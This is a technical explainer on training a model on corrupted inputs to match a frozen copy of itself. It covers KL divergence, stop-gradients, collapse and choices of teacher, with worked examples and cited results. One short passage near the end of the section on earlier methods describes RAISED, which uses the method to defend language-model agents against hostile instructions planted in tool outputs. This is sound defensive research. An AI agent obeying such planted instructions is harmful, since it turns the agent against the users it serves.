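# Training a model on corrupted inputs to match a frozen copy of itself

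## What is trained, and against what target

An image classifier that does well on clean photographs often does badly on the same photographs when they are blurred, noisy or compressed, even if a person would hardly notice the change. In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) show two neighbouring video frames that look identical. Their network gives "fox" a probability of 27% on one frame and 63% on the next.

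One remedy starts with a network that already works on clean inputs. An engineer copies the network and freezes the copy, so that its weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what a network computes) stay fixed. The frozen copy receives a clean input, and the original network receives a corrupted version of the same input. Training then adjusts the original until its output is close to the copy's. Because the copy's output is the target, nobody has to supply correct answers for the inputs.

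The network that sees the clean input is the teacher, and the network being trained is the student. A corruption is any change to the input that is meant to leave the right answer unchanged, such as noise, blur, a reworded question, or a misleading sentence added to a document. The method is a type of consistency training, which *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines as any procedure that encourages a model to produce similar outputs or internal states across related inputs without labelled target outputs.

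### One training step

A classifier computes a score for every class it knows. The score is called a logit and can be any real number. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Together, the probabilities form the network's output distribution. In a language model, the classes are the tokens (words and word fragments) of its vocabulary, and the model computes a separate distribution for each position in the text.

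Training needs a single number for how far the student's distribution $q$ lies from the teacher's distribution $p$. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

A term in the sum is negative when the student gives that class more probability than the teacher does, but the sum is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The KL divergence is not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. With $p = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $q = (0.9, 0.1)$, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is about 0.51 and $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ is about 0.37 (natural logarithms). The order also affects what kind of student training produces.

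In this role the divergence is the consistency loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. The whole method then fits in a few lines:

```
teacher = copy(student)            # same weights; these never change
repeat:
    x      = next clean input      # no label
    x_bad  = corrupt(x)
    p      = softmax(teacher(x))       # the target, a constant
    q      = softmax(student(x_bad))
    loss   = KL(p || q)
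    adjust the student's weights slightly to lower the loss
```

Only the last line changes anything, and it changes only the student, so the student moves towards a fixed target. The two networks are identical at the first step and would give the same output for the same clean input (leaving aside any randomness inside the network), so all of the initial loss comes from the corruption.

Li, Seltzer and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Domain Adaptation via Teacher-Student Learning*, described nearly this procedure for speech recognition: clone the student from the teacher, run both on paired recordings, backpropagate the error through the student alone, and repeat until the student stops improving. They also point out that, with the teacher fixed, minimising the KL divergence is the same as minimising the cross-entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, because the divergence's other term, $\sum_i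 p_i \log p_i$, does not involve the student. Many implementations therefore compute only the cross-entropy, so their loss levels off above zero even when the student matches the teacher perfectly, unless the teacher is completely certain.

For example, a classifier might have three classes: fox, dog and truck. Given a clean picture of a fox, the teacher outputs (0.70, 0.29, 0.01). Given a corrupted version, the student outputs (0.10, 0.10, 0.80), a fairly confident prediction of truck. The training step should move the student's distribution towards the teacher's.

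### What the target offers over a label

The more familiar way to make a classifier more robust is to corrupt the training images, keep their labels, and train as before. For the fox picture, the label gives the target (1, 0, 0). The teacher's target has 0.29 on dog and almost nothing on truck, so it also shows that this fox looks rather like a dog.

That extra information can be very useful. Training one network to reproduce the output distribution of another is called distillation, after *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). In that paper, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean used it to transfer what a large network had learned to a small one. In their example, a good network shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than the probability it gives "carrot". In one experiment they removed every handwritten 3 from the small network's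 training images. The small network still classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set correctly, once they had raised the constant added to its score for that class. They chose the size of this increase using the test set, so the figure is somewhat inflated. The small network had learned about 3s from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

In the frozen-copy method, the teacher and the student are the same size and start with the same weights, so their outputs on clean images already match when training begins. The student is trained to keep producing those outputs when the images are corrupted.

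The other gain is that the corrupted data need no labels. Li and colleagues measured this benefit using a teacher trained on 375 hours of transcribed recordings made for Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant. They mixed noise into recordings, then gave the originals to the teacher and the noisy versions to the student, using no transcripts at this stage. They compared the student with a network trained in the ordinary way on noisy recordings and their transcripts. The figures are word error rates in per cent, where lower is better.

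| Training | Original test recordings | Test recordings with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| 375 hours, original, transcribed (the teacher) | 15.62 | 18.80 |
| 375 hours, noisy, transcribed | 16.58 | 17.34 |
| Student, 375 hours of pairs, no transcripts | 15.32 | 16.66 |
| Student, 3,400 hours of pairs, no transcripts | 15.17 | 16.11 |

Training with labels on noisy speech improved results in noise but made them almost a percentage point worse on the original recordings. The student improved on both. Some of the original recordings were already noisy, which helps explain why the student beat its teacher on them, and it did so most clearly on the noisiest. It also did slightly better on the cleanest, which Li and colleagues leave as an open question. Adding the transcripts back as a second target brought no further improvement.

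Some of the gap between the student and the labelled model may come from their starting points rather than the softer target, because the student began from a network already trained on the original recordings and the labelled model apparently did not. The method also still depends on some labels, since the teacher was trained on 375 transcribed hours. It needs no labels for the corrupted data or any further data, which is why the student could use nine times as many hours.

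Training on the task itself with noisy inputs can similarly hurt image models. When Zheng and colleagues added noisy copies to the training data of an image-ranking network, its score (higher is better) fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 with moderate noise and 5,065 with strong noise. They concluded that the original task should be trained on clean images only, and noisy copies used only for the consistency loss. In *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) later found that this arrangement matched or outperformed ordinary data augmentation for specific transformations on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It was also more robust to distortions absent from training.

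The method doesn't need labels, but it does need pairs, a clean and a corrupted version of the same input. *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* (2020), an overview of the speech literature, lists this as a constraint. It is a mild one for noise, since anyone can add noise to a recording, but the artificial corruption has to resemble the real one. Li and colleagues also tested their students on CHiME-3, a set of sentences recorded in real noisy places. The student trained on 375 hours of Cortana pairs had a slightly higher error rate than the unadapted teacher (23.67% against 23.16%), and it took 3,400 hours of pairs to bring the error down to 19.89%. Pairs from CHiME-3's own training recordings brought it down to 12.99%.

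Children's speech was even harder. Nobody can record an adult and a child saying the same sentence in perfect sync, so Li and colleagues raised the pitch of adult voices by computer. When the student started from a network already trained on some children's speech, training on the larger collection lowered the error rate for girls from 18.38% to 16.65% but raised it for boys from 22.98% to 29.20%.

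### The two assumptions

All of this assumes that the teacher's prediction on the clean input is good. *AnchorPrompt* (2026), which applies the idea to models that take in sound and text, states that this prediction serves as the student's target even where it differs from the true answer. If the teacher mistakes the fox in the clean picture for a dog, the student learns to predict "dog" for the blurred one, and without labels nothing in the loss corrects the error. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, call this hazard confirmation bias. They also note that softmax outputs are usually inaccurate outside the training data, so the teacher's 0.29 on "dog" may not reflect the right amount of uncertainty.

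Skipping the inputs on which the teacher is unsure is a partial safeguard, because the teacher's confident mistakes still get through. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) compute the consistency loss only where the highest class probability on the clean input passes a threshold, which is 0.5 on ImageNet and 0.8 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The fox at 0.70 would pass the ImageNet threshold but not the CIFAR-10 one.

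The second assumption is that the corruption does not change the right answer. Xie and colleagues write this as $f^*(x) = f^*(\hat{x})$, where $f^*$ is the perfect classifier, $x$ the original input and $\hat{x}$ the altered one. Whether this holds depends on the task as much as on the corruption. In *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Laine and Aila (2016) followed standard practice and mirrored the CIFAR-10 pictures, because mirroring does not change which object a picture shows. They only shifted pictures of house numbers and did not mirror them.

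Severe corruption also makes the assumption harder to justify. A heavily blurred photograph of a fox is still a photograph of a fox, but its pixels may no longer contain anything that distinguishes a fox from a dog. *AnchorPrompt* replaces the clean target with the phrase "CANNOT DETERMINE" when the training masks the sound completely or adds noise a hundred times as powerful as the sound.

### Earlier methods and their teachers

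Most of the well-known work before 2020 came from semi-supervised learning and did not use a frozen copy. In semi-supervised learning, a few examples have labels and most have none, and the network trains on the labels and on a consistency loss at the same time. Training often starts from scratch, so there is no competent network to copy at first. *A Survey on Deep Semi-supervised Learning* (Yang, Song et al., 2021) describes the teacher–student arrangement as the most common structure in this line of work. The methods differ mainly in what serves as the teacher.

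*Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced virtual adversarial training, in which the teacher is the network itself, with its current weights, run on the clean input. This synchronised teacher changes at every step along with the student. The corruption is unusual because the algorithm searches, for each input, for the small change that would shift the output distribution most. The search needs no labels because it measures the shift from the network's own output on the clean input. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), a fuller account of the method, reports an error of 14.87% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, against 18.56% for random changes of the same size.

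Zheng and colleagues' stability training also uses the current network's output on the clean input as its target. They don't describe using a separate copy or holding the clean output constant while the weights change. Their setup was still fairly close to using a frozen copy, because they first trained the network on its original task and added the consistency loss only in a final phase, when they adjusted just the last layers.

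The Π-model of Laine and Aila has no clean side at all. One network processes the same input twice, each time with different random noise and alterations, and the loss is the squared difference between the two outputs. Each pass serves as the other's teacher. Tarvainen and Valpola kept noise on both sides but gave the teacher weights of its own, a running average of the student's:

$$\theta'_t = \alpha\,\theta'_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_t$$

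Here $\theta_t$ is the student's weights at step $t$ and $\theta'_t$ is the teacher's. With $\alpha$ at 0.999, the value used for most of training, the teacher trails the student by roughly a thousand steps. Averaging smooths out the student's fluctuations and produces better targets. On images of house numbers with 250 labels, this averaged teacher, called the Mean Teacher, had an error of 4.35%, compared with 9.69% for the Π-model.

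Unsupervised Data Augmentation, the method of Xie and colleagues, makes a new copy of the current model at every training step to serve as the teacher, so the teacher is synchronised rather than frozen. They call it a "fixed copy of the current parameters" because the training step treats the target as a constant. Their contribution was to use better corruptions, namely strong combinations of image edits and, for text, paraphrases made by machine translation into French and back. On film reviews, they reached an error of 4.20% with 20 labelled examples and a large unlabelled set.

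Training against a truly frozen copy comes from speech recognition, in 2017 work by Li and colleagues. *Improving noise robustness of automatic speech recognition via parallel data* (2019) uses the same setup, with a fixed teacher on clean speech, a student on noisy speech and no transcripts. The error rates for virtual adversarial training, the Mean Teacher and Unsupervised Data Augmentation come from networks with two advantages that this setup lacks: they also trained on correct labels, and their teachers improved during training.

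Recent work has returned to using a frozen teacher. In *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026) start teacher and student from the same pretrained image network. They freeze the teacher and give it clean images, while the student gets versions with heavy noise, heavy blur or up to 90% of the pixels blanked out. The student is trained to match the teacher's internal features and attention maps (which parts of the image the network weights most) instead of its class probabilities. Labels are used only afterwards, to fine-tune the student for a particular task. *RAISED* (2026) applies the approach to language-model agents, programs in which a language model calls tools and reads what they return. The corruption is a hostile instruction planted in a tool's output, and the target at each token is the frozen model's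 distribution without that instruction. Some of the student's inputs are left clean to keep it from drifting away from the original model when there is no attack.

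## The frozen copy and the stop-gradient

The training loop above keeps the target fixed in two ways, which are often confused. Freezing keeps the teacher's weights at their starting values throughout training. The stop-gradient applies within a single step. Each step adjusts the weights using the derivative of the loss with respect to each one, and the stop-gradient makes the software treat the teacher's output as a constant when it calculates these derivatives.

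A separate frozen copy makes the stop-gradient automatic, because changing the student's weights cannot change the copy's output, which is the target. When the same weights process both inputs, the target depends on the weights being trained, and the engineer has to add the stop-gradient explicitly. An engineer can share the weights by accident, since the Python line `teacher = student` gives the existing network a second name rather than copying it.

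A stop-gradient doesn't freeze the teacher. A synchronised teacher with a stop-gradient at every step still changes throughout training, because every update to the student also updates the teacher.

### How the clean output moves without a stop-gradient

If one network processes both the clean and corrupted inputs without a stop-gradient, training can reduce the consistency loss by moving the corrupted input's output towards the clean input's output, which is the aim. It can also reduce the loss by moving the clean input's output towards the corrupted one's.

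The size of the unwanted movement follows from the formula for the KL divergence. Let $p$ be the output on the clean input, $q$ the output on the corrupted one, and $z_k$ the clean logit of class $k$. Raising one logit changes every probability, because softmax makes them add up to one:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_k} = p_i(\delta_{ik} - p_k)$$

Here $\delta_{ik}$ is 1 when $i$ and $k$ are the same class and 0 otherwise. Differentiating the divergence gives

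$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z_k} = \sum_i \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_k}\left(\log\frac{p_i}{q_i} + 1\right)$$

The "+1" contributes nothing, since the changes in the probabilities cancel out. Substituting the first formula into what remains gives the teacher-side gradient:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z_k} = p_k\left[\log\frac{p_k}{q_k} - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

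The KL divergence is the average of the log ratios, weighted by $p$, so the bracket is positive for any class whose log ratio is above average. The probability of such a class is unusually high in the clean output relative to the corrupted output. Because the gradient for its logit is positive, gradient descent lowers that logit.

For the fox picture, the divergence is about 1.63, and the numbers are as follows.

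| Class | Clean output $p$ | Corrupted output $q$ | $\log(p/q)$ | Gradient on the clean logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.95 | +0.22 |
| Dog | 0.29 | 0.10 | 1.06 | −0.16 |
| Truck | 0.01 | 0.80 | −4.38 | −0.06 |

Descent lowers the fox logit and raises the other two. If the clean logits moved by the full amount of this gradient, the clean output would go from (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) to about (0.61, 0.37, 0.01). The network would assign a lower probability to "fox" for an intact picture of a fox only because it had misclassified a damaged version. A real update combines this gradient with the one on the corrupted output, which is larger in this example. But the loss doesn't favor agreement at the clean output over agreement elsewhere.

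In the extreme case, the network can ignore its input. If it outputs (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for every picture, the clean and corrupted outputs always match and the consistency loss is zero. The loss is also zero if the network answers "truck" with complete certainty every time. Either useless solution is called collapse.

A frozen teacher rules out a student that gives the same answer for every picture, as long as the teacher's own outputs vary. Suppose the teacher gives (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) for the fox and (0.01, 0.04, 0.95) for a picture of a truck. The student's best constant answer is the average of the two, which has a loss of about 0.58 per picture, while matching each target separately brings the loss to zero.

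A synchronised teacher with a stop-gradient protects less against collapse than a frozen copy does. The stop-gradient blocks the gradient through the clean output, but a constant output still has zero loss because the teacher becomes constant along with the student.

### The SimSiam experiment

The best-known demonstration of collapse comes from image networks that learn from scratch without labels. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) introduced SimSiam, a method that runs two randomly altered versions of a picture through the same network. A small extra network, the predictor, transforms one of the two outputs, and training pushes the result towards the other output, which a stop-gradient holds constant. The loss depends on the angle between these two vectors (lists of numbers) and has a minimum of −1.

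Chen and He then removed the stop-gradient and changed nothing else. The loss dropped to −1 almost at once, and the output became the same vector for every picture. They also trained a simple classifier on each network's outputs, using ImageNet's labels. It reached 67.7% accuracy with the stop-gradient and 0.1% without it, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. The constant output is the real evidence of collapse. Chen and He point out that chance-level accuracy would not prove it, because a network whose training diverges can score just as badly.

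The experiment also separates the effect of the stop-gradient from that of the averaged teacher. The developers of BYOL, an earlier method with an averaged teacher, believed the averaging helped prevent collapse, and at first reported 0.3% accuracy without it. Chen and He observe that an averaged teacher always includes a stop-gradient, because gradients never update its weights, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. SimSiam works without an averaged teacher. BYOL's developers later reached 66.9% without the averaging by raising the predictor's learning rate tenfold.

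But in this setting, the stop-gradient is not enough by itself. When Chen and He kept it but removed the predictor, accuracy again fell to 0.1%. In their standard version, each altered picture serves once as the input and once as the target. Without a predictor, the gradients from the two halves of the loss then add up to a gradient with the same direction as if there were no stop-gradient, but half the size. A version in which each picture had only one of these roles also failed without the predictor.

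The reason the combination works is less certain. Chen and He suggest that training alternates between improving the network for fixed targets and recomputing those targets. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) instead attributes the effect to a part of the gradient that counteracts what all the outputs have in common.

SimSiam starts from random weights, so its targets are initially meaningless. A trained network already produces useful outputs, so removing the stop-gradient may not ruin it within a few steps. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary training can quickly reach the collapsed solution.

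### When labels are also present

With a labelled loss added, a constant output no longer minimizes the whole objective. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction has a cross-entropy of $\log 10$, or about 2.30, against the correct labels. A correct and consistent network can bring both the labelled loss and the consistency loss close to zero.

In *R-Drop*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021) run each labelled example through a network twice with dropout, which switches off a random selection of its internal units on each pass. They add the KL divergence between the two predictions, in both directions, to the labelled loss and let gradients flow through both passes. On German-to-English translation, the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) rose from 34.64 to 37.25. They see updating through both passes as an advantage, and criticise an earlier method for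 sending gradients through only one.

Their setting is also more forgiving than one that pairs a clean input with a corrupted one, because both passes have the same kind of random damage. Neither output is a better target than the other, and there is no clean prediction to degrade. BLEU still depended on the weight of the consistency loss. It was 36.05 at a weight of 1, peaked at 5, and fell to 36.95 at 10.

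Wu, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentation-induced Consistency Regularization for Classification*, tested the stop-gradient in a similar labelled setting. Their method, CR-Aug, alters each input twice, trains on the label for both versions, and adds a consistency loss in which one of the two outputs is held constant. They repeated the training without the stop-gradient:

| Data set | Accuracy without stop-gradient | Accuracy with stop-gradient |
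|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (pictures) | 83.21% | 84.88% |
| Audio-MNIST (spoken digits) | 97.45% | 99.41% |

In one run without the stop-gradient, their accuracy fell to zero after five epochs (passes through the training data), despite the labels. They suggest either collapse or vanishing gradients as the cause. A constant answer would be right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and about 1.7% of the time on their 60-way audio task, so an accuracy of exactly zero looks more like a numerical failure. The gains in the table are specific to their main loss, which is based on the angle between the two outputs. With KL divergence and a stop-gradient, the audio model reached only 97.13%, slightly below the angle-based version without a stop-gradient.

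So labels remove the constant solution, but a stop-gradient may still help. *Regularizing Class-wise Predictions via Self-knowledge Distillation* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2020) uses both. For each picture, the target is the network's output on a different picture with the same label, so the network learns to produce similar distributions for two photographs of the same bird species. The paper computes the target with what it calls a "fixed copy" of the weights and stops the gradient to avoid collapse, citing Miyato and colleagues. As in Unsupervised Data Augmentation, this copy always holds the current weights, so the teacher is synchronised. On a collection of bird photographs, the error rate was 46.00% with ordinary labelled training and 33.28% with this method. This comparison measures the effect of the whole method, not of the stop-gradient alone.

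The frozen-copy method uses no labels. Only the teacher's outputs, which vary across inputs and stay fixed during training, keep the student from learning to give the same output for every input.

### Frozen, averaged and synchronised teachers

With the gradient stopped, the remaining choice is how quickly the teacher's weights should follow the student's. If the teacher is frozen, neither the student's mistakes nor its improvements affect the targets. Both affect the targets immediately if the teacher is synchronised, and with a delay if it is averaged.

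Most recent comparisons come from on-policy self-distillation. In this method, the student model writes an answer, and a teacher derived from the same model scores it token by token. The teacher has information that the student lacks, such as a worked solution or feedback on an earlier attempt. As in the corruption method, one version of the model sees a better input than the other. The aim is different, though, because the student is meant to gain abilities that the original model did not show.

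The most detailed comparison is in *When Should the Teacher Move?* (Guo, Bi and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, on chemistry questions. It stopped the gradient through the teacher in every run and varied only how the teacher's weights changed. Scores are the share of held-out questions answered correctly.

| Teacher's weights | After 100 steps | After 300 steps |
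|---|---|---|
| Copied from the student at every step | Stopped at step 16 | – |
| Copied every 2 steps | 0.225 | – |
| Copied every 50 steps | 0.755 | 0.000 |
| Average, 10% of the student added per step | 0.645 | – |
| Average, 4% of the student added per step | 0.713 | 0.713 |
| Frozen | 0.697 | 0.725 |

The synchronised run failed very early. Its outputs grew to almost 17,000 tokens by step 14, and Guo and colleagues ended the run without testing it. The stop-gradient did not prevent this failure, which was different from collapse to a constant output. They attribute the failure to the teacher no longer holding any earlier state that could correct the student's drift.

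Copying every 50 steps looked best after 100 steps but failed completely later. The copy at step 150 happened to be made while the student was unstable. The student's score fell from 0.744 at step 187 to zero at step 189, and later copies only reproduced the damage. The same schedule failed in all three repeated runs on chemistry and all three on biology, but not in the single runs on physics and tool use.

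The students of the frozen and averaged teachers finished with similar scores. The averaged teacher's student peaked at 0.798 and then declined, while its output distributions grew steadily less certain. The frozen teacher's student peaked at only 0.738 but declined little afterward. The small difference between their final scores doesn't show which teacher is better, because the frozen result comes from one run and repeated runs with the averaged teacher varied by about 0.012.

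Guo and colleagues got the best final score, 0.806, by copying the student into the teacher only after the student's rewards had clearly improved and its answer lengths were stable. That rule requires a way to check answers, which training without labels does not normally have.

Several other comparisons favour a slowly averaged teacher:

- *Language models learning new tasks.* *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports that a frozen teacher was stable but consistently did worse than an averaged one, and that training diverged when the student served as its own teacher.
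- *Image generation.* *D-OPSD* (2026) found a frozen teacher stable and effective, a direct copy of the student unusable, and a very slow average ($\alpha = 0.9999$) best.
- *Image generation from improved prompts.* In *PE-OPSD* (2026), a frozen teacher kept pace with an averaged one early in training but levelled off at a lower score.
- *Questions about videos.* *VISD* (2026) compared a synchronised teacher, one copied every 10 steps and an averaged one. The averaged teacher gave the best final reward.

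An averaged teacher can follow the student slowly or quickly. *PE-OPSD* trained for 500 steps and did best with $\alpha = 0.999$. The original weights still make up about 61% of that teacher at the end of the run ($0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$), so it was closer to a frozen copy than the word "averaged" suggests. Image quality fell sharply with $\alpha = 0.9$, where the teacher trails the student by only about ten steps.

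An averaged teacher can also do worse than a frozen one. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) compared a frozen teacher with one whose weights moved 5% of the way toward the student's at each step. The student of the averaged teacher lost more of its reasoning ability. Training had made the student more confident and its answers shorter. As the teacher's weights moved toward the student's, its targets became more confident too, which reinforced the change in the student. An averaged teacher can reinforce harmful changes in the student as well as improvements.

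In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of on-policy self-distillation, Robert and Qader (2026) conclude that no one has yet systematically compared the update rules while keeping the teacher's extra information the same. They argue that a frozen teacher soon becomes obsolete because it doesn't improve with the student. This applies less to training on corrupted inputs, where the usual aim is to preserve the original network's behaviour on clean ones. If that network's predictions on clean inputs are good, the student may not improve on them much. However, in one experiment with a noisy student, covered under text generation below, a frozen teacher did worse than a synchronised one.

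The ceiling depends on the teacher's input as well as its weights. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, froze a copy of Qwen3-8B and gave it full solutions to mathematics problems that the student had to solve unaided. The student's average score on three competitions, using its best checkpoint for each, rose from 62.13% to 66.67%. The frozen teacher could raise the student above its starting point because the teacher's input contained more information than the student's. With corrupted inputs, the extra information is whatever the corruption removed, so the consistency loss doesn't train the student to do better than the teacher does on clean inputs, though it doesn't rule this out.

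The teachers also differ in how much memory and computation they need. A synchronised teacher needs no second set of weights, only an extra pass through the network for the clean input. Frozen and averaged teachers generally need memory for a second set. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that an averaged teacher takes up more GPU memory without slowing training down. Because a frozen teacher's weights and the clean inputs don't change, an engineer can run the teacher once over the data and store the outputs. These take little space for a classifier with a few classes, but for a language model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the full distributions for a single answer of 1,024 tokens come to about 150 million numbers. If the student writes new text at every step, the engineer can't store the teacher's outputs in advance.

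### Behaviour on clean inputs

The loss compares the teacher's output on a clean input with the student's output on a corrupted version of it. If the student never receives clean inputs during training, the loss doesn't measure its behaviour on them, so freezing the teacher doesn't guarantee that the student will still treat clean inputs as it originally did.

Suppose blurring lowers the fox logit by 2 on every picture. The student could correct for this by adding 2 to its fox logit on every input. Its outputs on blurred pictures would then match the targets exactly, and the loss would be zero. But on a clean picture of a dog, for which the original network gave (0.29, 0.70, 0.01), the student would give about (0.75, 0.25, 0.00) and answer "fox".

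Real networks can often tell blurred pictures from sharp ones and adjust only where needed, so this damage is not inevitable. Li and colleagues' speech students, for example, performed better on the original recordings after training. Robert and Qader describe mixed evidence on the wider problem of new training erasing older abilities. One study they review found that self-distillation reduced this forgetting, and another found that it led to more forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also cite *RL's Razor*, which found that forgetting grows with the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, measured on the new task. If the same holds here, severe corruptions carry a greater risk of forgetting, because the student has to move further from its starting outputs to match the target.

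Preserving the student's original behaviour on clean inputs requires both a frozen teacher and some clean inputs in the student's training. *RAISED* leaves some of the student's inputs clean for this purpose. With a frozen teacher, the loss on those inputs starts at zero and rises as soon as the student's predictions change. With a synchronised teacher, the two models' predictions always match on clean inputs, apart from any randomness inside the network, so those inputs produce no loss and no correction however far both models have drifted. An averaged teacher resists sudden changes but gradually follows slow ones.

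## The direction of the KL divergence and zero-forcing

The training loop above measures the student's error with $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, with the teacher's distribution $p$ first and the student's distribution $q$ second. Exchanging the two gives a second loss:

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

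Forward KL weights the log ratio for each class by the teacher's probability, so the student's errors count most on classes where that probability is high. Reverse KL weights by the student's probability instead, so errors count most on the classes that the student rates as likely. For the fox picture, the forward loss is about 1.63, as before, and the reverse loss is about 3.20.

### Names, software and common practice

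Papers label the two directions differently. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) also calls forward KL "teacher-to-student" and reverse KL "student-to-teacher". *LEAF-OPD* (Pang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a parameter $\beta$ that is 0 for forward KL and 1 for reverse KL.

The order of arguments in software libraries adds to the confusion. PyTorch's `kl_div(input, target)` computes KL(target ‖ input), so passing the student's log-probabilities first and the teacher's probabilities second gives forward KL. Keras takes the target first.

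The formula in a paper may not match the KL direction used in its experiments. Pang and colleagues write their training objective with forward KL, then explain in a later section that their main experiments used reverse KL. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) notes that a self-distillation paper by Shenfeld and colleagues reports reverse KL while its code computes forward KL. The reliable way to tell the direction is to check which model's probabilities multiply the log ratio.

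Most older consistency methods use forward KL, from the clean prediction to the corrupted one. Miyato and colleagues define the virtual adversarial training loss for a general divergence, with the clean prediction as its first argument. *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) writes the loss as the KL divergence from the clean output to the perturbed one. Unsupervised Data Augmentation uses the same order.

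Reverse KL is common in on-policy training of language models, including several methods from 2026 in which the teacher's input contains something the student's lacks. The habit comes from comparing whole answers instead of single tokens. For whole answers, reverse KL is an average over the student's answers and forward KL is an average over the teacher's, so starting from this formula ties reverse KL to on-policy text. Zucchet and Linderman argue for separating the two choices. A loss that compares the models token by token can use either direction with text from either model.

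### The gradients on the student's logits

Let $z_k$ now be the student's logit for class $k$. Only the term $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$ of the forward loss depends on the student, and the derivative of $\log q_i$ with respect to $z_k$ is $\delta_{ik} - q_k$. Since the teacher's probabilities add up to one,

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z_k} = -\sum_i p_i(\delta_{ik} - q_k) = q_k - p_k$$

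The forward gradient is simply the student's probability minus the teacher's. For the reverse loss, the derivation is the same as for the teacher-side gradient in the previous section, with the two distributions exchanged:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{\partial z_k} = q_k\left[\log\frac{q_k}{p_k} - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right]$$

For the fox picture, the two formulas give these values:

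| Class | Teacher $p$ | Student $q$ | Forward gradient | Reverse gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.60 | −0.52 |
| Dog | 0.29 | 0.10 | −0.19 | −0.43 |
| Truck | 0.01 | 0.80 | +0.79 | +0.94 |

Under both divergences, gradient descent lowers the truck logit and raises the other two. Forward KL raises fox about three times as much as dog, because the student is about three times as far below the teacher on fox. Reverse KL raises them by similar amounts, because its formula multiplies each logit's gradient by the student's probability, which is 0.10 for both. If the logits moved by the full gradient, the student's probabilities would become about (0.27, 0.18, 0.54) under forward KL and (0.26, 0.24, 0.49) under reverse KL. With reverse KL, the student moves more probability off the wrong answer but learns less about which of the other two is right.

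The bracket in the reverse gradient can also temporarily move a logit in the wrong direction. As Pang and colleagues note, descent lowers a logit only if its log ratio exceeds the KL divergence. Suppose the student outputs (0.10, 0.40, 0.50). Its probability for dog is already above the teacher's 0.29, but the reverse gradient on dog's logit is −0.63, so descent raises that logit further. This happens because the student's much larger error on truck raises the KL divergence above dog's log ratio. The forward gradient on dog's logit is +0.11, so descent lowers it.

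### Zero-forcing and mass-covering

Each direction heavily penalizes one kind of error. The reverse loss contains $q_i \log(q_i/p_i)$, which grows without limit as $p_i$ approaches zero unless $q_i$ shrinks too. Training therefore pushes the student's probability toward zero wherever the teacher's is near zero, which is called zero-forcing. The forward loss contains $p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which grows without limit as $q_i$ approaches zero while $p_i$ stays positive. The student therefore has to keep some probability wherever the teacher has some, which is called mass-covering.

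A student that can reproduce the teacher exactly satisfies both demands. Otherwise there is a trade-off between them, and the direction of the KL divergence affects how it is resolved. Suppose the teacher outputs (0.495, 0.01, 0.495) for a picture that could show a fox or a truck but almost certainly not a dog, and the student can produce only the two outputs below.

| Student's output (fox, dog, truck) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
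|---|---|---|
| Spread: (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Peaked: (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the spread output, which keeps both of the teacher's plausible answers but also gives a third of the probability to dog. Reverse KL is lower for the peaked output, which avoids dog but gives almost no probability to truck. A peak on truck would have the same reverse loss as the peak on fox, so the student's starting point may determine which answer it keeps. This is a risk with corrupted inputs, because the corruption may already have moved the student towards the wrong one.

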